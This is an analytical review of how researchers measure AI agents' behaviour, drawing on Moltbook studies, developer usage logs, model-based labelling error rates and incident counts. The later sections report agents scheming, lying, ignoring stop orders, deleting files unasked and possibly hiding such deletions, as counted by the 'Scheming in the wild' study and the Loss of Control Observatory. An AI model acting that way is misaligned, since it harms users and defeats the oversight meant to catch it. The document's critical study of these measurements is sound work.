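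Of the 629 accounts that Li first classed as autonomous, 474 (75%) posted nothing in the later part of his data. He suspects that their owners had been experimenting and lost interest. The 75% figure means little without the equivalent for human-leaning accounts, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 93% of all accounts with at least five posts or comments had gone quiet more than two days before their data ended. Some owners may also have registered again under a new name after the reset, in which case the same agent would appear in the data as one that left and another that arrived.

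Li's results give good reason to doubt that the famous posts came from agents acting alone, but they don't establish that people wrote them. Better evidence of that came from Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who, according to Li, traced several viral screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist. To test the timing method directly, owners would need to share logs from their own machines, which could show whether a heartbeat or a typed instruction came before each post. Some research still overlooks this problem. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026), which appeared in May, cites earlier work as suggesting that the site offers an "objective, uninfluenced view" of autonomous systems.

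### Do Moltbook's agents adapt to feedback?

Two studies of the site seem to contradict each other on whether agents respond to upvotes. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *MoltNet* that agents respond strongly to social rewards, while Li and colleagues report that agents ignore feedback. Both teams measured the content of posts with embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

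Feng and colleagues found each account's most upvoted post and compared the account's posts before and after it. Among accounts with the highest total scores, about 60% of posts came after the top one, compared with about 35% among accounts in the middle of the ranking. For 9,214 accounts, they also compared posts with the account's description of itself. After the top post, 71% of these accounts wrote posts less like their descriptions, and average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256.

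Neither result shows an effect of upvotes, because Feng and colleagues report no baseline for what would happen without such an effect. If an account has n posts and its top post is equally likely to be any of them, the expected share of posts after it is (n − 1) / 2n. This is 33% for an account with three posts and approaches 50% for an account with many. The 35% is roughly what chance would produce for accounts with three or four posts. The 60% is above chance, but an account's most popular post may have tended to come early, because attention was easier to get in the site's early days. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the share of posts with any comment fell from 90% to 32% around 5 February.

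The evidence of drift away from self-descriptions has a similar weakness. Feng and colleagues found that an account's posts become less similar to its self-description over the first week, so later posts should be less similar than earlier ones whichever post is used to divide them.

Li and colleagues split each account's posts into consecutive blocks of ten and picked out the three highest-scoring and three lowest-scoring posts in each. They then checked whether the next ten posts moved towards the high-scoring posts and away from the low-scoring ones. As a baseline, they shuffled the scores at random within each block and repeated the calculation. The real and shuffled results were almost identical, with averages near zero.

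Most of the disagreement comes from measuring different things, so both sets of figures can be right. An account could post more often after a success without changing what it writes about, and its posts could drift away from its self-description without becoming more like its popular posts.

The data and periods differ as well. Li and colleagues' data end on 8 February and exclude any post that appeared more than 1,000 times unchanged. Feng and colleagues' data run to 28 February, and 57% of the posts are short machine-readable commands for creating a digital token, including 356,389 on 9 February alone, the day after the other data set ends. An account that began issuing these commands after its top post would seem to abandon its personality, regardless of what readers thought of that post. The samples of accounts differ too, because the block method needs at least 20 posts from an account,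 while the average in the larger data set is seven.

The null result is the more convincing of the two because its test used a shuffled baseline. The test may still have missed a weak effect, because when most posts score zero, the "best" and "worst" three in a block of ten hardly differ. It is also unclear whether the agents could have learned from votes at all. Li and colleagues list Moltbook's agents as having memory, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues say they keep none between sessions. This probably depends on how each owner set up the agent. Running the shuffled test on the longer data set, without the token commands, would show whether the period studied matters.

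### Longer windows on the same site

Zerhoudi and colleagues appear to have published the study of Moltbook that covers the longest period, with 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days, from 27 January to 9 March. Most other data sets cover the first two weeks or less, according to a comparison in *The Moltbook Files* (2026). These periods overlap, and Feng and colleagues built their data set by merging ten public collections, so studies that agree have often analyzed the same posts. Even basic counts can conflict. Feng and colleagues count more than 350,000 posts on 9 February, while Zerhoudi and colleagues date the surge in posting to 11 and 12 February, at about 149,000 posts a day.

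The longer window shows that the owner of a Moltbook agent only partly controls its configuration, because the site can change it for every agent at once. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared activity before and after six changes to Moltbook's instruction files. When the site redesigned the heartbeat checklist around 1 March, daily posts fell by 48%. General encouragement, such as advice to upvote good posts, had little effect until it became a step in the checklist.

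They call these changes natural experiments, but there was no comparison group, and other things changed at the same time. New accounts made 88% fewer posts and comments on their first day after the site began limiting newcomers on 8 February. But the wave of token commands began at about the same time, and accounts created only to issue commands would hardly comment anyway. The average newcomer still made 3.57 posts on the first day, above the new limit of three, so the site can't have enforced it fully.

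Some findings don't depend on who controlled the accounts. Li, Feng and colleagues, and Zerhoudi and colleagues all measured how often an account that received a comment from another sent one back, and got 1.1%, 2.9% and 3.3%. The figures they cite for human networks start at about 20%. Li had only 11.6% of the comments, which probably lowers his figure. The claim that accounts on Moltbook rarely answered one another is well supported, but it covers one site over a few weeks and doesn't show whether agents left to themselves would behave the same way.

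*The Moltbook Observatory Archive* could extend the record, since its software keeps collecting data and publishes regular updates. But most accounts go silent within weeks, so a longer archive will mostly capture successive groups of new accounts rather than follow the same ones over time.

### Persistent identifiers and their privacy cost

Many of these problems would be easier to solve if each agent had a persistent identifier tied to a verified owner. Researchers could count the people behind 1.5 million registrations and recognise an agent that came back after a reset. If each agent also signed its posts with a private cryptographic key, someone who broke into the site's database could no longer post in its name.

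An identifier would not show whether a post was the agent's decision or its owner's, because the signature is the same either way. It would also stay the same when the owner replaced the model, so researchers would still need a record of the agent's configurations.

China has designed a national system of this kind. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) described it in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* before its public launch, which they expected in the third quarter of 2026. Several of them work for the institutions that run it. A person proves their identity once to a service of the Ministry of Public Security, which then gives the State Information Center, a government body, a reference number instead of the person's name. The Center links this number to the public key of each agent the person registers. The ministry doesn't know which agents the person has registered, and the Center doesn't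 know who the person is, so identifying an agent's owner requires information from both, which a legal authority can compel them to provide. When an agent uses an online service that requires accountability, it presents a proof that it has a verified owner, without revealing who the owner is.

The loss of privacy is considerable, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Each agent has the same public identifier everywhere, so services that pool their records can build a profile of what it does. The profile contains no name, but an agent that books one household's appointments may reveal which household it serves. The Center can also link all of one person's agents. Because both institutions belong to the same state, protection against that state depends on its courts and procedures, with no cryptographic barrier.

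The system would also leave gaps for researchers. Registration is voluntary, so registered agents may differ from unregistered ones. If an agent starts sub-agents to handle parts of a task and they share its key, their actions look identical to its own. People may also sell their verified status, as they have under other real-name schemes, and one verified person can register any number of agents. A study that enrols its own agents could avoid some of the loss of privacy by issuing identifiers that work only within the study.

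He and colleagues reported no results, but they published in advance what they hope to measure. They plan to report the numbers of agents and owners, what difficulties people had registering, how much misuse was observed, how often authorities traced an owner, and whether agents sign their actions in practice. They also commit not to treat an absence of tracing requests as proof that the system deters misuse, since it could equally mean that few people joined.

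The counts of agents and owners would give the ratio of agents to owners, which became known on Moltbook only through a security failure. The misuse figures may be harder to use, because government rules could limit operators to publishing broad ranges. If the operators reported 50 cases of misuse among "more than 100,000 agents", readers would know only that the rate was below 5 per 10,000 agents. He and colleagues also allow for an index of the number of agents, set to 100 at launch. Combined with regular counts of misuse, this index could show whether cases per agent were rising, though not how common they were.

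## Reading the usage records that developers publish

Companies that sell agents can see much of what researchers studying Moltbook had to guess. When somebody uses a developer's own product, the developer can see from its logs which account started the session, when the agent called each tool and when the person stepped in. Outsiders see only what the developer publishes from those logs. Anthropic's February 2026 study deserves the closest reading because it used two very different kinds of log and described the weaknesses of both.

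### Single tool calls and whole sessions

The first source was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, the interface through which customers' own software sends requests to the Claude models. Thousands of customers use it, so the sample includes agents that Anthropic did not build, such as ones that sort customer-service requests or trade cryptocurrency. Anthropic can estimate what share of calls edit a file or send an email, but because it can't reliably join these requests into sessions, it can't tell how long an agent worked or what happened after a mistake.

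Sampling by call also gives more weight to agents that make many calls. Suppose one agent makes 200 calls to finish a programming job and another makes 2 calls to answer a customer. If each completes 1,000 jobs, programming accounts for half of the jobs but 99% of the calls. Anthropic found that software engineering made up nearly 50% of tool calls, so it probably makes up a smaller share of the jobs that agents do.

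Anthropic could not tell from a single call whether a trade went through or was simulated, or whether somebody later reviewed the agent's work in the customer's own system. One of the riskiest groups of calls involved planting hidden code to steal access keys, and Anthropic believes that many calls of this kind came from security evaluations. The sample mixes these tests, which resemble the software firm's staged attack, with real work.

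The second source was Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish and link sessions from the same account. Anthropic can therefore measure how long the agent works between contacts with its user, and how supervision differs between new and experienced users. But people use Claude Code overwhelmingly for programming. Neither source can show, for example, how long a customer-service agent typically runs before a person checks it.

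### Turns, approvals and interruptions

Anthropic measured how long each turn in Claude Code lasted, from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat from mid-January.

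Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same. The rise therefore applies to a very small share of turns and doesn't show that the agent typically works twice as long now. A long turn also doesn't necessarily mean that the agent worked independently. Turns get longer when users set bigger jobs or the model is slow, and shorter when several sub-agents divide the work.

Anthropic infers a "deployment overhang", meaning that agents could handle more autonomy than people give them. It compares the longest turns in its usage records with an estimate from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The comparison doesn't support the inference, because METR's figure is the time a person would need, and an agent might finish the same task in 20 minutes. Anthropic itself warns that the two measures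 are not directly comparable.

Anthropic's data on its own staff provide better evidence. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This suggests that staff could supervise it less without getting worse results. But employees of an AI company are unusual users, and Claude judged how hard the tasks were and whether they succeeded.

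Supervision also varied with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in roughly 20% of their sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among users with about 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced ones. Anthropic suggests that people stop approving each step and instead watch the agent and intervene when something goes wrong. This is plausible, since a user who approves every step can refuse the next one and has less need to interrupt. But we can't tell from the curves alone whether individual users changed or heavy users differed from the start.

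Software can log a turn's length or an interruption directly, but the main API results required a judgement about each call. Anthropic reported that 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, that 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and that 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. The last figure does not measure the rate of harm, because irreversible actions include things like emailing a customer, which the agent's user usually wanted.

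### How a model labels records that nobody reads

Claude made those judgements. For each sampled call, it received the conversation so far, the customer's standing instructions and a written question, such as whether a person was involved. It returned a label or a score, or could answer that there was too little context to tell. Anthropic's system then grouped similar calls, dropped groups with too few calls or customers, and gave researchers the totals. The researchers could not inspect the underlying records by hand, so they checked the labels against internal data where possible.

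When a behaviour is rare, even a small labelling error can produce more false detections than real ones. Suppose a coding agent deletes files that nobody asked it to touch in 1 of every 1,000 sessions, and its developer wants to measure how often this happens. The labelling model catches 90% of these sessions but also wrongly flags 1% of the other sessions. The table shows what the developer would report from 100,000 sessions in January, and what it would report in December under two assumptions.

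| Month | Sessions with a real unwanted deletion | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 100 | 1% | 90 | 999 | 1.09% |
| December, if real deletions double | 200 | 1% | 180 | 998 | 1.18% |
| December, if only the false-positive rate doubles | 100 | 2% | 90 | 1,998 | 2.09% |

The January figure is about eleven times too high. Worse, a real doubling looks like a rise of 8%, while a year with no change in the agent's behaviour looks like a near-doubling. The false-positive rate could rise because the developer switched to another labelling model or, even with the same model, because users began to bring jobs with many legitimate deletions that are easy to mistake for unwanted ones, such as clearing out old databases.

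If the developer knows the error rates, it can correct the figure. Let t be the true rate, s the share of real cases that the model catches, and f the false-positive rate. The reported rate m is

m = s × t + f × (1 − t), so t = (m − f) / (s − f).

The formula gives the correct answer of 0.1% when m = 1.089%, s = 90% and f = 1%. But if the developer believes that f is 0.9%, it gives 0.21%, about twice the true rate. Somebody would have to read about 38,000 ordinary sessions to estimate f to within a tenth of a percentage point with 95% confidence, and privacy rules exist to prevent that kind of reading.

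The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's figure of 0.8% for irreversible calls. A false-positive rate of 0.8% would produce that figure even if no call were irreversible. Some calls certainly are, but the figure can't be used to establish a trend unless the label's error rate is known and stable.

Errors matter less for common behaviours. In Anthropic's manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no human involvement, but it sometimes misclassified unsupervised calls as supervised. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. If Claude misclassified one in five unsupervised calls, the true share of calls with human involvement would be 66% rather than the estimated 73%.

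Despite this problem, human supervision probably does differ between simple and complex tasks. Claude classified 87% of calls on the simplest tasks as having human involvement, compared with 67% of calls on highly complex ones. For the true shares to be equal, Claude would have to have wrongly detected human involvement in at least 61% of the calls on the simplest tasks that had none, a much higher error rate than "sometimes" suggests.

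Using Claude to label Claude's actions may also leave some errors unrecorded. If the agent deletes a folder because it misread an ambiguous request, for example, a labelling model from the same family may misread the request in the same way and record nothing unusual.

### Two larger studies of coding agents

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) extends the record to seven months, with 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A model labelled each session by type of work, the user's apparent expertise and whether the session succeeded. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent running and configuring software rose from 14% to 21%, and the share spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled to about 20%. In a typical session, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80% of those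 about how to do it.

Anthropic compared some of these labels with automatic records. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code contained code changes. This is a useful check on an easy label, but a count of changed lines can't confirm that a user was an expert or got what they wanted. The labels also agreed with a stronger model's labels in most sessions, but two models can make the same mistake. Anthropic says that sessions may be too long and complex for people to label reliably as a standard for comparison.

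The main finding on expertise shows how the same events can affect two labels. Sessions with users whom the model rated as novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, against 28% to 33% for intermediate users and above. Verified success required evidence such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. One clue to expertise was whether the user tended to correct the agent or the other way around. If a session goes badly for reasons unrelated to the user, the transcript may make that user look like a novice. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad occupational group, but those controls don't remove an error that affects both labels.

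The data also exclude Claude Code sessions that a script starts with a single prompt, as well as use through other companies' programming environments. Anthropic says the excluded non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity. Much of it runs inside automated systems without a conversation, so the finding that people make most planning decisions doesn't extend to the work people watch least.

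*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analyses a second developer's logs, from OpenAI's Codex. Weekly users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. The study separates personal accounts, organisational accounts and OpenAI's own workers. In one week in June, about 29% of Codex users at OpenAI had five or more agents running at once at some point. Roughly two-thirds of users in the other two groups never ran two at once. A developer's results from its own staff, like Anthropic's fall from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions, are therefore a poor guide to how its customers use agents.

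Johnston and colleagues also report that users are setting longer tasks. They used a model to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of personal users who made at least one request estimated at more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. The sample was 0.1% of personal accounts, drawn from users who allowed OpenAI to train on their data.

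The share of people with "at least one" request of a given kind is a risky measure when people use a product more each month, because every extra request is another chance to count. Suppose one request in 1,000 gets the eight-hour label. About 2.1% of people who send 21 requests a month will have at least one labeled request, compared with 25.6% of people who send 296, even if every label is a false positive.

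More requests per user probably don't explain the whole rise, though. Under this simple model, requests per user would have to increase 14-fold to produce the eight-hour result. They would have to increase only 2.8-fold to raise the share of users with at least one request worth an hour or more from 35.4% to 70.2%, as happened. So the mix of requests, or the way they were labelled, probably changed as well. The share of all requests in each category would show the trend more clearly.

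Codex's measured share of AI output also depends heavily on how the average is taken. Among engineers at outside organisations, the average person produced 26.8% of their AI output through Codex and the rest through ChatGPT. Yet Codex accounted for 88.3% of those engineers' combined AI output, because the people who used it produced far more. Which product people used is also an imperfect measure of whether they used an agent. In one week, 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used an external tool.

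### Browsing agents and public tools

Perplexity, a company best known for AI search, has studied how people use the agent in its Comet web browser. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of millions of interactions with the browser and its assistant. Productivity and learning made up 57% of requests to the agent, and 55% of requests were for personal use. Over time, users tended to move towards topics that demanded more thought. Comet came out on 9 July 2025 (AI Agent Index, *Comet*) and the study appeared on 8 December, so the study can cover at most about five months of public use.

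In Perplexity's next study, *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026) tried to compare the company's agent, Computer, with its simpler and less autonomous Search product on the same tasks. They matched sessions that began with nearly identical requests to the two products. Computer worked on its own for 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for Search. They estimate that Computer cut the time to finish a task from 269 minutes to 36, and they report a 55% lower rate of dissatisfaction per request.

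Matching the first request rules out the possibility that Computer simply received different questions, but the users and their aims may still differ. Someone who asks Search about a competitor's prices may want a quick answer, while someone who types the same words into Computer may want a finished spreadsheet. The 269-minute figure is also only an estimate of how long a person would take with Search alone.

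Researchers can study agents' tools without any developer's logs. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. They all use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. Stein, of the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, sorted them into tools that read data, tools that analyse it, and tools that act on the world, such as by editing a file or sending money. Tools that act rose from 27% to 65% of use over the 16 months.

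"Use" here means downloads, which were available for about a quarter of the tools. A download doesn't show that an agent ever called the tool. Tools come in packages called servers. If an analyst credits each download of a server to every tool in it, adding an editing tool to a popular server can look like a shift towards action, even if agents behave as before. Stein's result is good evidence that people are making and obtaining more tools that let agents act. It is weaker evidence that agents act more often, and it leaves out tools that companies build for themselves and never publish.

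Surveys can cover some of that private use. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) drew on 306 valid survey responses and 20 in-depth interviews, including cases on insurance claims and human resources. But only 111 answers covered how far a system had progressed towards deployment, and only 35 gave its number of users. A survey of builders can describe kinds of work that developers' reports miss, but it can't provide an error rate per session.

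### What the records have in common

| Study | Unit | Period | Population | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026, API | Tool call | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Agents that customers built on Claude | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, February 2026, Claude Code | Turn or session | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Code users | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Session | October 2025 to April 2026 | Interactive Claude Code users | Anthropic |
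| Johnston and colleagues | User, request or unit of output | August 2025 to June 2026 | Codex users, including OpenAI workers | OpenAI |
| Yang and colleagues, Comet | Request | Within July to December 2025 | Comet users | Perplexity |
| Stein | Published tool or download | November 2024 to February 2026 | Public MCP tools | Anyone who collects the public records again; the data set is available on request |

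These differences make it hard to say how much of agents' work is programming. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls on Anthropic's API. Software-related tools make up 67% of the tools that Stein found and 90% of the downloads. On Comet, the two largest topics are productivity and learning. These figures can all be right, because they count different things (calls, published tools, downloads and requests) and people choose Comet and Claude Code for different reasons. Averaging them would not give the share for all agents.

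Only Stein's study tracks its measure for more than a year, and it doesn't observe agents at work. The developers' studies observe agents more closely, but outsiders can't recalculate their results.

### Who chooses the questions

A developer that studies its own agent decides what to measure, how to define it and whether to publish the results. None of the developers' headline results is a rate of unwanted actions, such as deletions that no user asked for. Perplexity's dissatisfaction rate comes closest, but the headline figure, "55% lower", only compares two of Perplexity's own products, so readers can't tell whether users were dissatisfied with one request in five or one in 500.

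Developers also choose which statistics to emphasize. Anthropic's post leads with the 99.9th percentile of turn length, on the grounds that the longest turns show where autonomy is heading. It could have led with the median, which was stable, and concluded that little had changed. Because the post reports both figures, readers can judge for themselves.

The developers also have a commercial interest in the conclusions. Anthropic argues that requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, because experienced users approve individual actions less often and interrupt the agent more. But the study did not compare harm in sessions with and without approval, so it can't show how much harm such a rule would prevent. The rule would also make Anthropic's own product less convenient. The Codex study lists an OpenAI affiliation for all six authors,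 and the two professors from Columbia and Wharton contributed as paid contractors.

None of this shows that the figures are wrong. Anthropic volunteered that its longest turns had become shorter and that its labels overstated human involvement, though neither helps its case. That is a reason to trust what it published, but readers still can't know what results a company left out. Police and insurers see some of Waymo's crashes, whereas only the customer and the developer may see an unwanted deletion by an AI agent.

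### What developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 prominent agents and shows how little most developers disclose about them. The researchers looked for 45 pieces of public information about each agent as of 31 December 2025. Of the 240 entries about safety, evaluation and social impact, 135 were blank. They found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 agents and no information about third-party tests for 23. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety categories.

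Staufer and colleagues also gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries. About 23% replied in some form, but only four of the 30 entries received substantive comments. The researchers conclude that voluntary reporting is not enough and that governments may need to make reporting mandatory.

A blank entry means that the researchers found nothing public, so the company may have run tests without publishing the results. The Index is based on documents rather than tests of behaviour, so it does not measure what agents do. It does show that a company can publish a usage study without disclosing safety evaluations. Perplexity published a study of hundreds of millions of Comet interactions, yet the Index lists no safety evaluation specific to Comet.

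### Privacy and outside access

Developers have good reasons not to publish their logs. People give coding agents legal filings, clinical data and financial reports, and a transcript can identify its author even without a name. The minimum group sizes in Anthropic's system protect those people, but they can also hide rare behaviours. If an agent failed badly for only two customers, researchers might never see the failure.

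Because of privacy, outsiders can't have the transcripts, but they could still choose some of the questions. For example, an outside group could write a definition of an unwanted deletion, have the developer run the labelling model on its own systems, and receive only totals and error rates.

Researchers can already test some of the labels without access to private data. Anthropic and OpenAI have published the instructions they gave their labelling models, and SWE-chat is a public collection of transcripts of real sessions between open-source programmers and coding agents. Anthropic used it for examples of its own categories. Anybody could apply the published instructions to those sessions, check the results by hand and estimate a false-positive rate. The rate might be different for private company work, but it would be a starting point.

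European law does not yet give researchers clear access to data on all AI agents. The EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines. This right might extend to an agent inside a large search engine, but a coding agent on a programmer's own machine doesn't obviously belong to either category.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) write in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU's AI Act covers most agents because they meet its definition of an AI system. But most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, which may exclude many agents. The EU has delayed those duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties and a voluntary code that explains how to meet them. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the Act's reliance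 on self-regulation and occasional oversight. The Act appears to give independent researchers no general right to access agents' logs.

Customers may be a more promising source. The software firm doesn't need Anthropic's permission to study its own developers' sessions, and Claude Code supports OpenTelemetry, a common standard for recording what software does. Several firms could agree on definitions and pool their counts without sharing code. This would not work for every product. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents provide detailed records of their actions, while 12 either offer no usage monitoring or only notify users when they reach a limit.

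Websites could also keep records if they could recognise the agents that visit them. Seven of the 30 agents publish stable identifying details that a website can verify, and only ChatGPT Agent signs each request cryptographically. Six present themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. A shop that counted abandoned orders by type of visitor could measure ChatGPT Agent's share fairly well, but it would probably count those six agents' orders as people's.

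## Reading counts of reported incidents

None of the developers' usage studies gives a rate of unwanted actions, so public claims about such actions mostly rest on incidents that users, researchers and journalists report. For example, The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) described a sharp rise in reports of AI systems lying and ignoring instructions. Such a count depends on what agents do, but also on how much people use them, what people post and who collects the posts.

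### Four factors in one count

The number of incidents in a collection is the product of four factors:

reported incidents = U × E × P × C.

U is the number of uses, E is the number of events per use, P is the chance that somebody notices an event and publishes a report of it, and C is the chance that the collector finds that report.

Suppose customers run a coding agent for 1 million sessions in a month, and in 1 of every 1,000 sessions it deletes files nobody asked it to touch. That makes 1,000 events. If users describe 1 in 50 of them in posts and a collector finds half of those posts, the collection gains 10 incidents. It would gain 20 if customers ran twice as many sessions, if the agent became twice as likely to delete files, if users became twice as likely to post, or if the collector found every post. The agent's behaviour changes in only one of these four cases.

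Better searching can sharply raise a count, as counts of software flaws show. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that could find security flaws on its own, and both Anthropic and OpenAI then began using such models to look for flaws in critical software. Epoch AI (2026) found that notable organisations published around 2,500 serious flaws in July, about five times the monthly record before the announcement. Most of these flaws were presumably there already, since programmers probably did not start making five times as many mistakes within three months.

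The formula uses a single average, P, for very different events. A user who loses a whole drive is more likely to post about it than one who loses a temporary file, so a shift towards bigger accidents can raise the count even if the number of accidents stays the same. The formula also leaves out false reports, and real collections contain some.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The best-documented count of this kind comes from *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026). The three researchers, from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, searched the social network X for signs of *scheming*, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. Their count also includes "scheming-related" behaviour that falls outside this definition, such as an agent openly ignoring an order to stop.

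| Step | Rule | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The post mentions AI, contains a word suggesting scheming or a strong reaction, and has an image or a link to a shared chat | 3,391,950 posts |
| First screening | A cheap language model removes posts that are clearly unrelated and keeps borderline ones | 183,420 posts |
| Scoring | Claude Opus 4.6 reads the text and images and scores the evidence from 0 to 9; posts with at least 5 remain | 895 posts |
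| Merging | Software groups posts about the same event, and the researchers check the most widely shared cases | 698 incidents |

The 183,420 "transcripts" in the paper's abstract are posts that passed a deliberately loose filter, and more than 99% of them failed the next step.

Most of the 698 remaining incidents only just qualified, with 516 scoring 5, the minimum. A score of 5 means that scheming-related behaviour was a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error, but the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or the report raised some doubts about credibility. With a minimum of 6, the researchers would have counted 182 incidents. One incident scored 8 and none scored 9.

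To check the model's scoring, two people rated 52 posts by hand. The model agreed with their joint verdict slightly better than they had agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is good evidence that the model can rank posts roughly as an expert would. But the researchers picked the 52 posts partly to include an example of each behaviour, so the check is weak evidence of how often the model wrongly gives an ordinary post a high score. If it did so for only 0.1% of the 183,420 posts, about 180 of the 895 high scores would be wrong.

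A steady error rate couldn't have produced the rise in incidents, though. Incidents made up 0.21% of screened posts in the first month and 0.60% in the last. If 0.1 percentage points of each figure were false, the true share would have risen from 0.11% to 0.50%, a proportionally steeper rise than the reported one. Errors could explain the rise only if the error rate grew, perhaps because users began to post longer logs, with more text that the model could mistake for deceit.

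### What the rise in posts controls for

Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 65 incidents between 12 October and 12 November 2025, and 319, or 4.9 times as many, between 9 February and 12 March 2026. From the first period to the second, the number of posts that passed the first screening grew by a factor of 1.7, from 31,159 to 53,449, and the number of posts that mentioned AI with a negative reaction grew by a factor of 1.3.

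These comparisons make it unlikely that the count rose only because people on X complained more about AI. The increase in complaints would account for a rise of about 1.7 times, which leaves a factor of 2.9 unexplained. The researchers' statistical tests also make chance an unlikely explanation, but they can't show which of the four factors changed.

The number of posts is a poor substitute for the number of uses. Screened posts include complaints about chatbots and repeated accounts of one famous case, whereas many of the credible incidents involve agents. If people moved from chatbots to agents during the winter, when OpenClaw and several new coding models came out, the opportunities for an agent to override an instruction could have grown much faster than the number of posts. Users may also have learned to attach a clear log of what the agent did instead of a vague complaint, so more posts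 would score at least 5 even if people posted no more often.

The table gives three ways to reach a 4.9-fold rise. All of the inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

| Explanation | Change in uses | Change in events per use | Change in reporting | Change in count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents behave worse | 1 | 4.9 | 1 | 4.9 |
| More use and more reporting | 3 | 1 | 1.63 | 4.9 |
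| Agents behave better | 7 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 4.9 |

In the middle row, use triples, users become 1.63 times as likely to publish a report that passes the screening, and agents behave as before. A threefold rise in use over five months is plausible. OpenAI's Codex gained users faster than that in the first half of 2026, although it is only one product and the periods only partly overlap.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that wider use or a change in reporting could explain the rise. They also say they don't know how many interactions there were in total, which they would need to estimate how prone agents are to scheming.

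Users can post only what they notice, so the count misses covert behaviour such as a deletion that an agent successfully hides. If agents became better at hiding what they do, P would fall, and the count could fall even as their behaviour got worse.

### The July 2026 figures

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience now runs this monitoring as the Loss of Control Observatory, with UK government funding. According to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), the Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July, nearly twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 in 2026 so far.

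July's count looks less dramatic next to the earlier figures. A count of 300 in 31 days is 9.7 a day, compared with 10.0 a day for the 319 incidents of February and March. If July's total was only a little over 300, the daily rate had roughly returned to its early March level. This comparison assumes that the Observatory still collects and scores posts in the same way.

June also seems to have had unusually few reported incidents. If July had about 300 and June about 150, and the total of 1,600 runs to the end of July, then January to May averaged about 230 a month. Even if the total also includes 300 incidents from August, that average is about 170. Much of the near-doubling may therefore reflect a low starting point. The near-doubling alone is weak evidence about the trend, which would be clearer from a monthly series that used the same method throughout.

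Most of the people who posted this year's cases were software developers using AI at work, according to Eastern Eye. The Observatory expects its figures to be too low because somebody has to notice an event, recognise that it matters and post it on X. The total is surely too low, but the counts can show the trend only if the share of events they miss stays constant. News that hundreds of agents had worked together in a hacking campaign drew attention to the subject that summer and may have made users quicker to post.

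Other collectors get very different totals. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from all kinds of AI, added 148 incidents from May to July. That is about half of what the Observatory recorded in July alone, although the database covers a wider range of systems. The database draws heavily on news stories, which seldom cover incidents such as an agent overwriting a programmer's files.

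Collections can also overlap. The tracker described in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, so a similar trend in both would not be independent confirmation. An automated monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists news coverage of the Observatory's July count as an AI incident, under the title *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*. Adding the Observatory's and the OECD's collections together would count those 300 incidents and then count the news about them as one more.

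### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) took more care over what one record represents in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record has a source and a supporting quotation.

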